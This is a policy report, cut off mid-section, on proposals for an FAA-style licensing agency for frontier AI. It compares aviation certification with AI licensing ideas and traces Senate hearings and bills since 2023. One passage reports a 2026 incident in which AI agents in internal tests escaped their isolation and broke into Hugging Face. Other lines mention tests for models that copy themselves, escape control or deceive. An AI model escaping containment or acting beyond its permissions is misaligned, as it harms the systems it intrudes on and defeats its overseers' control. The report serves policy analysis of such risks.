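# Proposals for an FAA-style licensing agency for frontier AI

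## How does the FAA license aircraft, manufacturers, airlines and pilots?

Since 2023, US lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have proposed a federal agency that would have to approve the most capable AI models before release, and in some versions before training. The proposed agency is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, the factories that build the aircraft, the airlines that fly them and the pilots. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

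Four terms recur in the debate. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A license is government permission that an activity legally requires, and the government can refuse it, attach conditions to it or revoke it. Approval regulation is a kind of licensing in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI built on the FAA's procedures, gives this usual definition. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which the rules cover a model. A developer that plans to train a model above that amount has to apply for a license.

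Before a new airliner can carry paying passengers, the FAA has to issue five kinds of certificate to several different holders.

| Certificate | Who holds it | What the FAA approves | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The manufacturer | A design | Part 21, with Part 25 for airliners |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer | A factory and its quality system | Part 21 |
| Airworthiness certificate | The aircraft's owner | One individual aircraft | Part 21 |
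| Operating certificate | The airline | A company that flies commercially | Parts 119 and 121 |
| Airman certificate | A pilot, mechanic or other individual | A person's competence | Part 61 for pilots, Part 65 for mechanics |

The part numbers belong to Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, better known as the Federal Aviation Regulations.

### From application to type certificate

The procedure for certifying a new design is in *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* of the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), an internal staff manual that the industry calls Order 8110.4C, explains how to run the process and divides it into five phases: conceptual design, requirements definition, compliance planning, implementation and post-certification activities.

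A manufacturer with a new passenger jet will normally brief the local FAA certification branch before it applies, so that the agency's engineers learn early about anything unusual in the design. The application consists of a form, a three-view drawing of the aircraft and some preliminary data. With it, the manufacturer must submit a more important document, the certification plan, and then keep that plan current. The plan describes the design and the kind of flying the aircraft will do, lists the rules that the manufacturer thinks apply, explains how it intends to show that the aircraft meets each of them, and includes a schedule. Under the Order, staff are to reject the application if the plan suggests that the applicant doesn't understand how much work is involved.

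An applicant generally has to meet the standards in force on the day it applied. An application for an airliner stays valid for five years, and a manufacturer that takes longer must either apply again or extend the application and accept a later version of the rules.

Early in the project, the FAA draws up the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet, and the applicant agrees to it. For an airliner, most of the list comes from Part 25, the airworthiness standards for transport category airplanes, and rules on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency make up much of the rest. (The engines need their own type certificate.) After that agreement, the FAA does not apply new policy to the project, except to unsafe design features that it has already required other manufacturers to correct. The applicant therefore knows the requirements before it does most of the work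 of showing that the design meets them.

When a design has a feature that the existing rules didn't foresee, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra standards for that one project. They must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules and may not raise it. The FAA usually publishes them for comment first. In the 1980s, small airplanes with load-bearing structures made of composite material needed special conditions. In 1993 the FAA revised Part 23, the code for small airplanes, to cover composites, and the special conditions were no longer appropriate. When a design doesn't meet the letter of a rule, the FAA can accept other features that compensate, or grant an exemption if the public as a whole would benefit.

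All of this depends on an existing code of standards. A special condition fills a gap in that code, which already covers the rest of the aircraft.

For every item in the certification basis, the manufacturer then needs a means of compliance, an accepted way of showing that the aircraft meets it. This may be a ground test, a flight test, an engineering analysis, or an argument from similarity to something the FAA has approved before. For example, Part 25 requires that everyone aboard a full airliner can get out within 90 seconds. A manufacturer can show this by evacuating a cabin full of volunteers or, if the FAA agrees that the data would be equivalent, through analysis and smaller tests.

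The manufacturer does most of the testing and pays for the aircraft it tests. It must check that materials, parts and assembly match the drawings, and it may not alter the test article between that check and handing it to the FAA. The FAA may carry out any inspection or test it considers necessary. Official flight tests begin only after the manufacturer has shown that the structure complies, finished the ground tests and submitted the results of its own flight tests. They include at least 150 hours of operation to show that the aircraft and its systems are reliable, or 300 hours if the turbine engines are of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft. Testing must stop if the manufacturer's test pilot cannot or will not make a required flight, and it may resume only after the manufacturer has corrected the problem.

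In a practice called delegation, the FAA appoints people outside the agency, who may be the manufacturer's own employees, to inspect, test and approve data on its behalf. According to the Order, the FAA does this because heavy workloads limit its staff to direct involvement in a small fraction of certification work. Delegation drew severe criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Before issuing a type certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets all the applicable requirements, or compensates for any it misses, and that the aircraft has no feature that makes it unsafe for its category. Under Part 21, an applicant that satisfies both conditions is "entitled" to the certificate. The FAA does not consider whether the country needs another airliner or whether this manufacturer should build it.

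The certificate records the design, its operating limitations and the regulations the FAA found it to meet. It lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or otherwise ends it. An established manufacturer can also apply for a provisional certificate during official flight tests. For an airliner, the manufacturer must hold a US type certificate for another aircraft in the same category, and a prototype must have flown for at least 100 hours. The provisional certificate lasts twelve months and carries tighter operating limits.

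Changing a certified design means going back to the FAA. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major, apart from a separate category for noise. Major changes go through the same basic process as a new design. The holder of the original certificate can have it amended, while another company that wants to modify the aircraft applies for a supplemental type certificate. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate. Which of these categories a change falls into can make a large financial difference.

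### From the design to a flight with passengers

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design but does not authorize anyone to mass-produce it. The manufacturer can apply for a production certificate at the same time, but the FAA will not issue it before the type certificate exists. Under the federal statute, as OpenJurist reproduces it, the FAA must find that the duplicates will conform to the certified design. It must inspect a duplicate and may require tests. The manufacturer also has to describe its organization and quality-control procedures. The production certificate addresses the risk that a factory will build a sound design incorrectly, for example by leaving out a part.

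Each aircraft that leaves the factory then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA issues it to certify that the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The law firm Holland & Knight explained in a 2026 alert on Mondaq that aircraft in airline service must generally have a standard certificate in the transport category, rather than one of the special certificates the FAA grants for other purposes.

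The airline applies separately for an operating certificate. Part 119 sets out which companies need one, and the FAA looks at an applicant's management, manuals, training and maintenance before granting it. The certificate comes with operations specifications, which list the aircraft and the kinds of flying the FAA has authorized. Part 121 governs the airline's daily operations. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Statistical Reviews* page, Part 121 applies to air carriers whose airplanes have more than nine passenger seats or, for cargo, can carry more than 7,500 pounds.

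Finally, the FAA certifies people, most of whom will have earned their certificates years before the new jet existed. Both pilots of an airliner need an airline transport pilot certificate, which ordinarily requires 1,500 hours of flying under Part 61, and a type rating, which qualifies them to fly that particular model. Mechanics and flight dispatchers also hold airman certificates.

### Reports, directives and groundings

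The manufacturer's duties continue for as long as the aircraft flies. It must give owners instructions for keeping the aircraft airworthy. Under Part 21, the holder of a type certificate must also report thirteen kinds of occurrence to the FAA, including engine failures, fires that start in a faulty system, structural cracks and control malfunctions that interfere with normal handling. It must report within 24 hours of determining that the failure has occurred, with some extra time for weekends and holidays. Manufacturers of twin-engine airliners approved for long flights far from an airport must also report monthly on engine reliability. For flights up to three hours from a diversion airport, they must keep in-flight shutdowns across the world fleet at or below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours.

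If the reports or an accident reveal an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive under Part 39, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify aircraft already in service. It is illegal to fly an aircraft that does not comply. If the defect came from design data or manufacture, the manufacturer must give the FAA the data it needs to write the directive. The most drastic directives ground the aircraft until someone has found and fixed the fault. Directives work across a whole fleet because the earlier certificates ensure that its aircraft are alike, so what an inspector learns from one is evidence about the others.

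The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, determines the probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States, including any FAA failures that contributed, and issues safety recommendations. It also hears appeals when the FAA denies, suspends or revokes a certificate.

Most parts of this system came into play in January 2024, when a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people aboard suffered minor injuries. The next day the FAA grounded the 737-9s with the same panel until airlines had inspected them. The NTSB concluded that four bolts that should have secured the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The fault therefore arose in manufacturing, which the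 production and airworthiness certificates are supposed to cover.

### The safety record

Advocates of an FAA for AI often base their case on aviation's safety record. In 2024, *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. Even then, that count could only have been right for passenger flights, since the 2019 crash of an Atlas Air freighter in Texas killed three people. It is now out of date for passenger flights too. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines Flight 5342 collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. In November of that year, a UPS cargo jet crashed at Louisville, Kentucky, killing its three crew and people on the ground.

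The Washington collision damages the FAA's reputation more than it discredits the agency's certificates. The NTSB found that the design of the airspace around the airport, which is the FAA's responsibility, posed an intolerable risk. In that finding, it did not fault either aircraft's type certificate. Aviation's record supports the case for licensing only in part, because it is also the product of air traffic control, training and accident investigation.

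A current official rate for the United States is harder to give because the NTSB's accident tables, on a page it updated in April 2026, cover only 2005 to 2024 and so leave out both 2025 disasters. For 2024, the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports 321 deaths in US civil aviation, none of them involving a scheduled commercial airline. Worldwide, the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, and 394 people died on board, up from 244 the year before. Most accidents in such counts kill nobody, because the counts include accidents that cause only serious injury or substantial damage. The most common kind among airliners is an encounter with turbulence, with an average of 22.6 a year from 2020 to 2024, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026).

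Airline flying remains very safe despite two bad accidents, but the figures for private flying suggest caution about how much of that safety is due to design approval. General aviation, which is mostly noncommercial, had 300 deaths on board in 2024 and 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with zero for the major airlines. Many of those small aircraft also have type certificates, though to less demanding standards than an airliner's. But they mostly fly without an airline's two professional pilots, dispatchers and maintenance department, and without an operating certificate that the operator could lose.

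## Who called for an AI licensing agency, and why did they turn to aviation?

When Congress first debated licensing AI, in the spring of 2023, senators and witnesses compared it mainly to nuclear power and new drugs. Aviation came up that summer, at first as one of several licensed industries. Supporters of licensing disagreed about whether it should cover models, companies, or particular uses.

### The hearings of April and May 2023

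Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, made one of the early calls for licensing. On April 19, 2023, he warned a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that large models could help people make cyberweapons and biological weapons and run disinformation campaigns. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, he asked for "a licensing regime" and for guardrails around the models that developers were building. He was therefore proposing controls on the models themselves during development.

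The idea reached a much wider public four weeks later, on May 16, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology heard from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, New York University emeritus professor Gary Marcus, and IBM chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery. OpenAI had released its GPT-4 model two months earlier.

Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. Later in the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would impose if they were in charge. In *Transcript* by Hendrix (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, Altman answered that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and give it the power to revoke licenses. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as one for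 whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Sam Altman which models should require a license. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though the government would have to change it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, although he thought it would be harder to write. His examples were a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and a model that can help create new biological agents. Under his proposal, less capable models, including those from start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects, would not need a license. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licenses for future systems, as the industry approached artificial general intelligence, and not for what models could do in 2023.

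OpenAI had an obvious interest in these rules. It would have needed a license for its future models, but so would its competitors, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. Altman himself raised the danger of favoring large companies, saying that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that the government should avoid burdens only a company of that size could handle. He also saw one benefit in having few frontier developers, because the government would have fewer companies to watch.

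Marcus wanted a safety review, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for drugs, before a company released a system to something like a hundred million people. The developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and explain why the benefits outweighed the harms. Outside scientists would then review the case. After release, an agency would monitor the product and could recall it. Marcus did not want to stop research, and he thought a release to one million or ten million people could reveal problems while they were still small. Because review depended on the number of users, a developer could train a very capable model without permission as long as few people used it.

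Montgomery opposed licensing AI itself. IBM wanted what it called precision regulation, with rules for specific uses of AI and the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies using AI in those riskiest ways would assess their systems' effects, test them for bias and disclose information about the data and the model's performance. Axios (2023) reported a clear difference between OpenAI and IBM over licensing. Montgomery told Senator Lindsey Graham that she didn't think Congress should create an agency to regulate the technology, but that some tools could "potentially" need a license.

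When Senator Cory Booker questioned her later, she sounded more favorable to an agency and agreed that she could imagine the need for a specialized, nimble one. But she then described officials with the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI, which was close to her original position. IBM sells AI to other businesses and told the senators that it had no consumer platform. Rules for specific uses would have let it develop models without a license.

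Hirono pointed out that the same general-purpose tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud, so IBM's approach of regulating by intended use may miss most of what the tool can do. Montgomery answered this kind of worry by saying that existing agencies could already act against harm in their own fields, and that a company that discriminates in lending is responsible whether or not it used AI. Senator Chris Coons objected that those agencies lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need.

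Several senators supported a new agency. The law firm Pillsbury counted Richard Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Booker among them. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was doubtful because he thought regulated industries usually end up controlling their agencies. He asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law left gaps, such as mass-produced misinformation. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, was open to an agency but warned that the companies would "run circles around" one that lacked scientific expertise and money.

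### How aviation entered the debate

Graham introduced the nuclear comparison in May, arguing that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Welch made the same point near the end of the hearing, and Altman called it "a great analogy". Altman had already mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent for international rules. Marcus repeatedly brought up the FDA. Hirono asked whether the witnesses were thinking of something like the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and Booker spoke about the several agencies that regulate cars.

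The debate over licensing did not begin with aviation, at least not at the hearing that made licensing a national issue. No one there proposed the Federal Aviation Administration as a model or discussed how the government certifies aircraft. Airlines came up once, when Blumenthal listed industries in which mergers had reduced competition. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, published that day, named the FDA and the NRC as the models that senators and witnesses had cited.

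Five weeks later, in his written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. He noted that governments commonly license dangerous activities, such as air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He listed air travel first but did not mention type certificates or the FAA's other procedures. He suggested that a license might require a company to assess risks before deployment and adopt the best available security and deployment safeguards. He left open how to define the models covered and how to protect smaller firms.

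The same subcommittee held another hearing on July 25. In his opening statement (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024), Blumenthal said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. He suggested licensing companies engaged in "high-risk AI development", with testing and auditing by third parties or, preferably, the agency itself. He also wanted the agency to fund research into countermeasures against AI that escaped human control. He cared less about the agency's name than about its enforcement powers and resources.

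Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared AI with aircraft more directly at that hearing. He told the senators that models of the near future would resemble cars or airplanes, which are powerful and very useful but can kill people if designed badly or misused. He therefore wanted new models to pass demanding safety tests before release, with third parties and national security experts among the testers. Anthropic would have been subject to these tests. Amodei used the comparison to argue for testing and auditing, which a government can require without copying the FAA's system of certificates.

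These comparisons reflected different fears. Graham and Welch thought of nuclear power because some of the possible harms seemed very large and irreversible. Marcus worried that companies were releasing unreliable products to enormous numbers of people, and a drug review deals with a product's effects on its users. Amodei compared AI to a useful machine that can kill people if it is designed badly.

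### Four regulators compared

All four federal agencies that people have proposed as models require permission before some activity begins, but they ask for different kinds of evidence.

| Agency | What it approves | On what evidence | Who bears the burden | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Aircraft designs, factories, individual aircraft, airlines and people | Tests and analysis against detailed technical requirements | The manufacturer shows compliance with each requirement, and the FAA must agree | Manufacturers report failures, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet |
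| FDA (new drugs) | A drug for stated medical uses | Laboratory studies and clinical trials of safety and effectiveness | The drug company shows that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Companies report side effects, and the FDA can require warnings or further studies or withdraw approval |
| NRC (power reactors) | Construction and operation of a plant at a particular site | A safety analysis that covers the design, the site and possible accidents | The applicant demonstrates safety, and the NRC reviews the case | Inspectors work at the plant, and the NRC can order a shutdown |
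| FCC | Use of radio frequencies and, separately, devices that emit radio signals | For frequencies, eligibility and the public interest; for devices, measured emissions | The license applicant or the device manufacturer | The FCC polices interference, can fine violators and decides on renewals |

The FCC is the weakest comparison for safety, because it licenses frequencies mainly to stop users from interfering with one another. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a former FCC chairman wrote that the agency oversees more than three million such licenses. In his experience, the licenses came to protect the businesses that held them, and broadcasters persuaded the government to weaken or drop the public duties they had originally accepted. He preferred the FCC's rules for devices. Even Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, had to meet limits on its radio emissions, but the FCC didn't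 tell the manufacturer how to design it. He opposed licensing frontier AI but supported a new agency that would set and enforce standards like those for devices.

The case for an aviation-style agency starts from the fact that a company develops an airliner, like an AI model, once and then copies it. A design fault can affect every copy, so it makes sense to examine the design before many people depend on it. For the same reason, a fault in one aircraft can lead the FAA to act on the whole fleet. A fault in an AI model can likewise affect millions of users, and copies of a model are even more alike than aircraft are.

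Manufacturers also test aircraft repeatedly before the public flies in them. Airline accidents are rare even though people fly every day, so advocates can argue that strict approval is compatible with wide use. That argument is harder to make with nuclear power, because critics such as Reason blame the regulator for the industry's decline.

The FAA model is also attractive because its test is narrower than the FDA's. The FAA considers whether a design is safe, not whether the public needs the aircraft. A drug company must also prove that its drug works for the illness it is supposed to treat. Marcus wanted AI developers to show that benefits outweighed harms, which is much closer to the FDA's test. An agency applying his test to a model with thousands of possible uses would have to decide which benefits to count. It could avoid that decision by following the FAA and considering only safety,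 but it would need to know in advance what a safe model must do.

Supporters of the FDA model can reasonably reply that frontier models are closer to drugs than to aircraft in the kind of evidence available. Engineers understand the loads on a wing well enough to calculate when it will break, and they can then test the calculation. A drug company often can't predict a new drug's effects on the body from its chemistry, so it has to try the drug on people in controlled stages. Similarly, AI developers may discover a model's abilities only after training it.

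Proposals for an "FDA for AI" predate ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organization critical of the large technology companies, has traced them back to 2017. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt compared algorithms whose workings nobody can inspect to complex drugs. He also pointed out that the FDA gained its authority through a century of crises and against resistance at every stage. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell proposed drug-style trials for algorithms, with stricter scrutiny for some, just as the FDA treats medicines more strictly than dietary supplements. In *Safe before Sale*, Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein emphasized that the FDA is involved throughout a product's life, from before the design is complete to monitoring after sale.

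AI Now thought the main advantage of the FDA model was that it would make companies look before release for harms that the public might otherwise discover afterwards. It also warned that companies might treat certification as box-ticking or gain influence over the agency, and that a new approval system could distract from laws the government can already enforce. An agency modeled on the FAA would face the same risks.

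The nuclear model, unlike the others, shows how to regulate accidents that have not yet happened. The FAA learns a great deal from minor failures, which are common enough to show patterns before they cause a disaster. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for that, so the NRC relies heavily on analyzing hypothetical ones. If the main danger from AI is everyday unreliability, a regulator can learn from reports as the FAA does. An AI-assisted biological attack would be more like a reactor accident, because a regulator could not wait for several examples before deciding what to require.

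None of the four agencies fits frontier AI well on every point. Aviation regulation offers the best precedent for handling many copies of one design, but drug regulation is more useful as a precedent for testing products that their makers do not fully understand. Advocates of an FAA for AI need to explain why handling many copies matters more than testing, or borrow testing methods from elsewhere.

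### Licensing training or licensing release

Altman had mentioned both development and release in May without saying much about the difference. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July 2023, gave a more careful treatment and considered licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Its 24 authors came from universities, research organizations and companies, and included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They noted that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer.

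The paper contains almost the same sentence about air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking that Altman had sent to the Senate in June. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, so the two documents are probably not independent evidence that people were turning to aviation.

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. Examples of dangerous abilities included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model that only predicts which chemicals are toxic would fall outside the definition even if it was dangerous, because the authors thought narrower laws could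 deal with it.

The definition covers models that could have such abilities, whether or not anyone has found them. Otherwise, the rules would apply only after a developer had discovered the danger. As a first approximation, the authors suggested looking at models trained with very large amounts of computation. They admitted that their definition was still too imprecise for a law.

The paper gives three reasons why these models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers may be unable to prevent misuse once a model is widely used. And a model can spread quickly, for example if the developer publishes it or someone steals it, after which a regulator is unlikely to get it back. The FAA can ground a fleet of airliners because it knows where they are, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy of a leaked model.

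"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed standards for safe development, along with disclosure and reporting duties so that regulators would know what developers were doing. It argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. To make companies comply, the government could empower an authority to find and punish violations, or it could require a license, which a company would get only by showing that it complies before it acts.

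Under a deployment license, a developer would train a model and then ask permission to release it widely. The regulator could examine the finished model, along with test results on its dangerous abilities and findings from outside experts. It might allow an unrestricted release, require safeguards or refuse. Similarly, a company may develop a drug but cannot sell it until the FDA approves it.

A development license would apply earlier, before or during training. The regulator would have no finished model to test, so it would have to judge the developer's security, risk assessment and plans. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might be a necessary addition because a thief could steal a model before its release. Companies also use new models internally and give them to small groups of testers, and some models may never go on public sale. A license that applied only to release could miss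 both the theft and these uses.

Proponents of an AI licensing agency drew on aviation to argue for regulating development. A manufacturer needs a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft and must accept restrictions, even during research and development, because a test flight can endanger other people. This comparison supports some control of development, but not from the very beginning, since an engineer may design an airliner without permission and needs the certificate only when the aircraft is about to fly. A nuclear company, by contrast, must obtain a permit before it starts to build a reactor. Whether training a model is more like designing an aircraft or flying one depends on how dangerous the model is before anyone outside the company can use it.

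The paper argues that licensing should cover only the most dangerous activities, where other methods of regulation seem inadequate. It warns that licensing could place excessive burdens on developers of the AI systems that existed in 2023 and impose costs on new entrants. The minimum safety standards it proposes could apply without any license. Under these standards, a developer would assess a model's risks, invite outside scrutiny, follow set procedures in deciding how to release the model, and repeat the assessment if important new information emerged.

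According to a passage AI Now quoted from the paper, 52 percent of respondents in a January 2022 poll supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs. The poll predates ChatGPT and concerned a general idea, so it doesn't measure support for a detailed licensing law.

### From the 2023 framework to the 2025 bill

Blumenthal and Hawley published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a short outline without bill text, on September 8, 2023. The framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a license if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. They would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, control of data and reporting of harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit companies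 that applied for a license.

The framework combined two competing ideas from May. It would have licensed advanced general-purpose models whatever their use, as Altman had wanted for future systems, but also models in particular high-risk uses, which was closer to IBM's approach. By naming GPT-4, it covered a model already on the market, although Altman had told the senators that models at that level did not need a licensing agency.

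Hawley had said in May that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. The framework addressed that concern by setting strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff and by letting people sue companies, even licensed ones, over harm from AI. Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits over their users' posts, would not shield the companies.

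The senators discussed the framework with three witnesses on September 12. Microsoft president Brad Smith, whose company had invested heavily in OpenAI, supported licenses for advanced models in high-risk settings. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, doubted that any country or company could control AI development, because researchers around the world already knew the methods. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that half measures such as transparency rules and ethical principles left companies' basic incentives in place.

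On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower framework in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. The framework addressed extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable or intended for work in fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity.

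Under the four senators' proposal, a developer would have to notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. It would need a license only before release. Reviewers would consider whether the safeguards against those four risks were sufficient, and the license tier would determine how widely the company could share the model. Reviewers would not consider bias, copyright or unemployment, which had taken up much of the May 2023 hearing.

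The senators suggested that Congress could create a new agency, or give the task to a committee of existing agencies or to an existing department, such as Commerce or Energy. In December 2024, they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to create a review office within the Department of Commerce. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Hawley and Blumenthal took a different approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced on September 29, 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department would look for dangers such as loss of control over a system and its use as a weapon. Developers of these systems would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and training data. A company that deployed one of these systems without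 complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

This falls short of a full license because a developer had to take part in the program to deploy its model, but the model did not have to pass. A developer that took part could still release a model with alarming results unless another law prevented it. By contrast, an applicant for a type certificate has to show the FAA that the aircraft meets the requirements. Hawley and Blumenthal left that kind of approval for later. Their bill gave the Energy Department a year to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on what it had learned, which could include standards and licensing.

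Their choice of department also had more to do with the nuclear comparison of May 2023 than with aviation. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons, where staff are used to classified testing, and it has no role in certifying aircraft.

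## Which aviation certificates have an AI counterpart, and what is left out?

Most proposals for licensing AI adapt one FAA certificate, the type certificate, to cover a frontier model and the company that trained it. They place much lighter requirements on the companies and people who use the model. They also omit or only sketch several institutions that aviation safety depends on, including an independent accident investigator and a confidential system for reporting mistakes.

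### The certificates one by one

The closest counterpart to a type certificate is the model deployment card in *Certified Safe*. A regulator would issue the card once a developer had shown that its trained model met an agreed list of requirements. The card would state the conditions for deploying the model legally, much as a type certificate records an aircraft's operating limitations. The card would also come with instructions for continued safety, like the maintenance instructions an aircraft manufacturer gives to owners.

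A type certificate approves a fixed design, but an AI model's design is harder to define. A developer can leave the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, unchanged and still make it act very differently by rewriting its standing instructions, connecting it to new tools or switching off the filters that block dangerous requests.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the company's AI agents escaped the systems meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already in public use, but OpenAI had turned off its cyber filters for the tests (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).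 A certificate for such a model would have to cover the filters as well as the weights, and the developer would need separate permission to run the model without the filters.

About 95 percent of the agents were copies of another model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. A certificate required only before a developer sells a model would not have covered that one. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring authorization before training, but it lists unapproved use inside the company as one of the main enforcement difficulties.

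The production certificate has a less obvious counterpart. The FAA checks whether a factory can build the same aircraft repeatedly, but a computer can copy a model exactly, and comparing digital fingerprints will confirm that two copies match. The risk lies in how the developer stores and runs the copies, because a thief may steal the weights or an employee may run the model without its safeguards. An AI agency would therefore inspect the developer's security and data centers rather than a factory.

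The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 came closest to this, because it would have licensed companies. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests a lighter version, which Anthropic itself would have to follow. A large developer would have to protect its model weights and computer systems against outsiders and its own staff, test those defenses regularly, and give the government details on request. It would also certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework. No official would have to approve these arrangements in advance. Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so an agency that wanted to approve the arrangements would have to decide who is responsible for a rented data center.

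The natural counterpart to the operating certificate is a license for the deployer, the company or body that puts a model to use. IBM proposed rules on specific uses in 2023 but did not want licenses. The European Union's AI Act will give deployers of high-risk systems duties such as human oversight, also without making them apply for permission. Licensing deployers is difficult partly because there are so many of them. The FAA can examine every airline's management and manuals because there are few airlines, while millions of organizations use general-purpose models. An agency could plausibly license hospitals and electricity grid operators, but not every office that subscribes to a chatbot.

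The airman certificate has the weakest counterpart. None of the main US proposals would require a license for the engineers who supervise AI agents or the professionals who rely on a model's advice. Anthropic proposes that each developer name a corporate officer responsible for its safety framework, and it suggests exploring licenses for independent evaluators. But an evaluator's work is closer to that of the people the FAA appoints to inspect and approve designs than to a pilot's. An examination would also be hard to write. A pilot's type rating stays useful for years because the aircraft changes slowly, but a developer may replace a model within months, and there is no agreement yet on what a competent supervisor of several hundred agents should be able to do.

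Airworthiness directives, the FAA's binding orders on aircraft already in service, have attracted more interest since the break-in. Anthropic would let an agency require developers, in extreme cases, to restrict access to models already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced on July 23, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw or replace every copy at once, so a recall can be faster than grounding aircraft.

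Repairs are harder to verify in an AI model than in an aircraft. An inspector can open a panel on a Boeing 737-9 and see whether the bolts are there. A developer that retrains a model to remove a fault can check that the fault no longer appears in tests, but it can't inspect a specific part to confirm the repair. The retraining may also have changed something else.

The Kill Switch Act also might well not cover the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, a gap its sponsors may not have intended. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

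### One model, three organizations and a hospital ward

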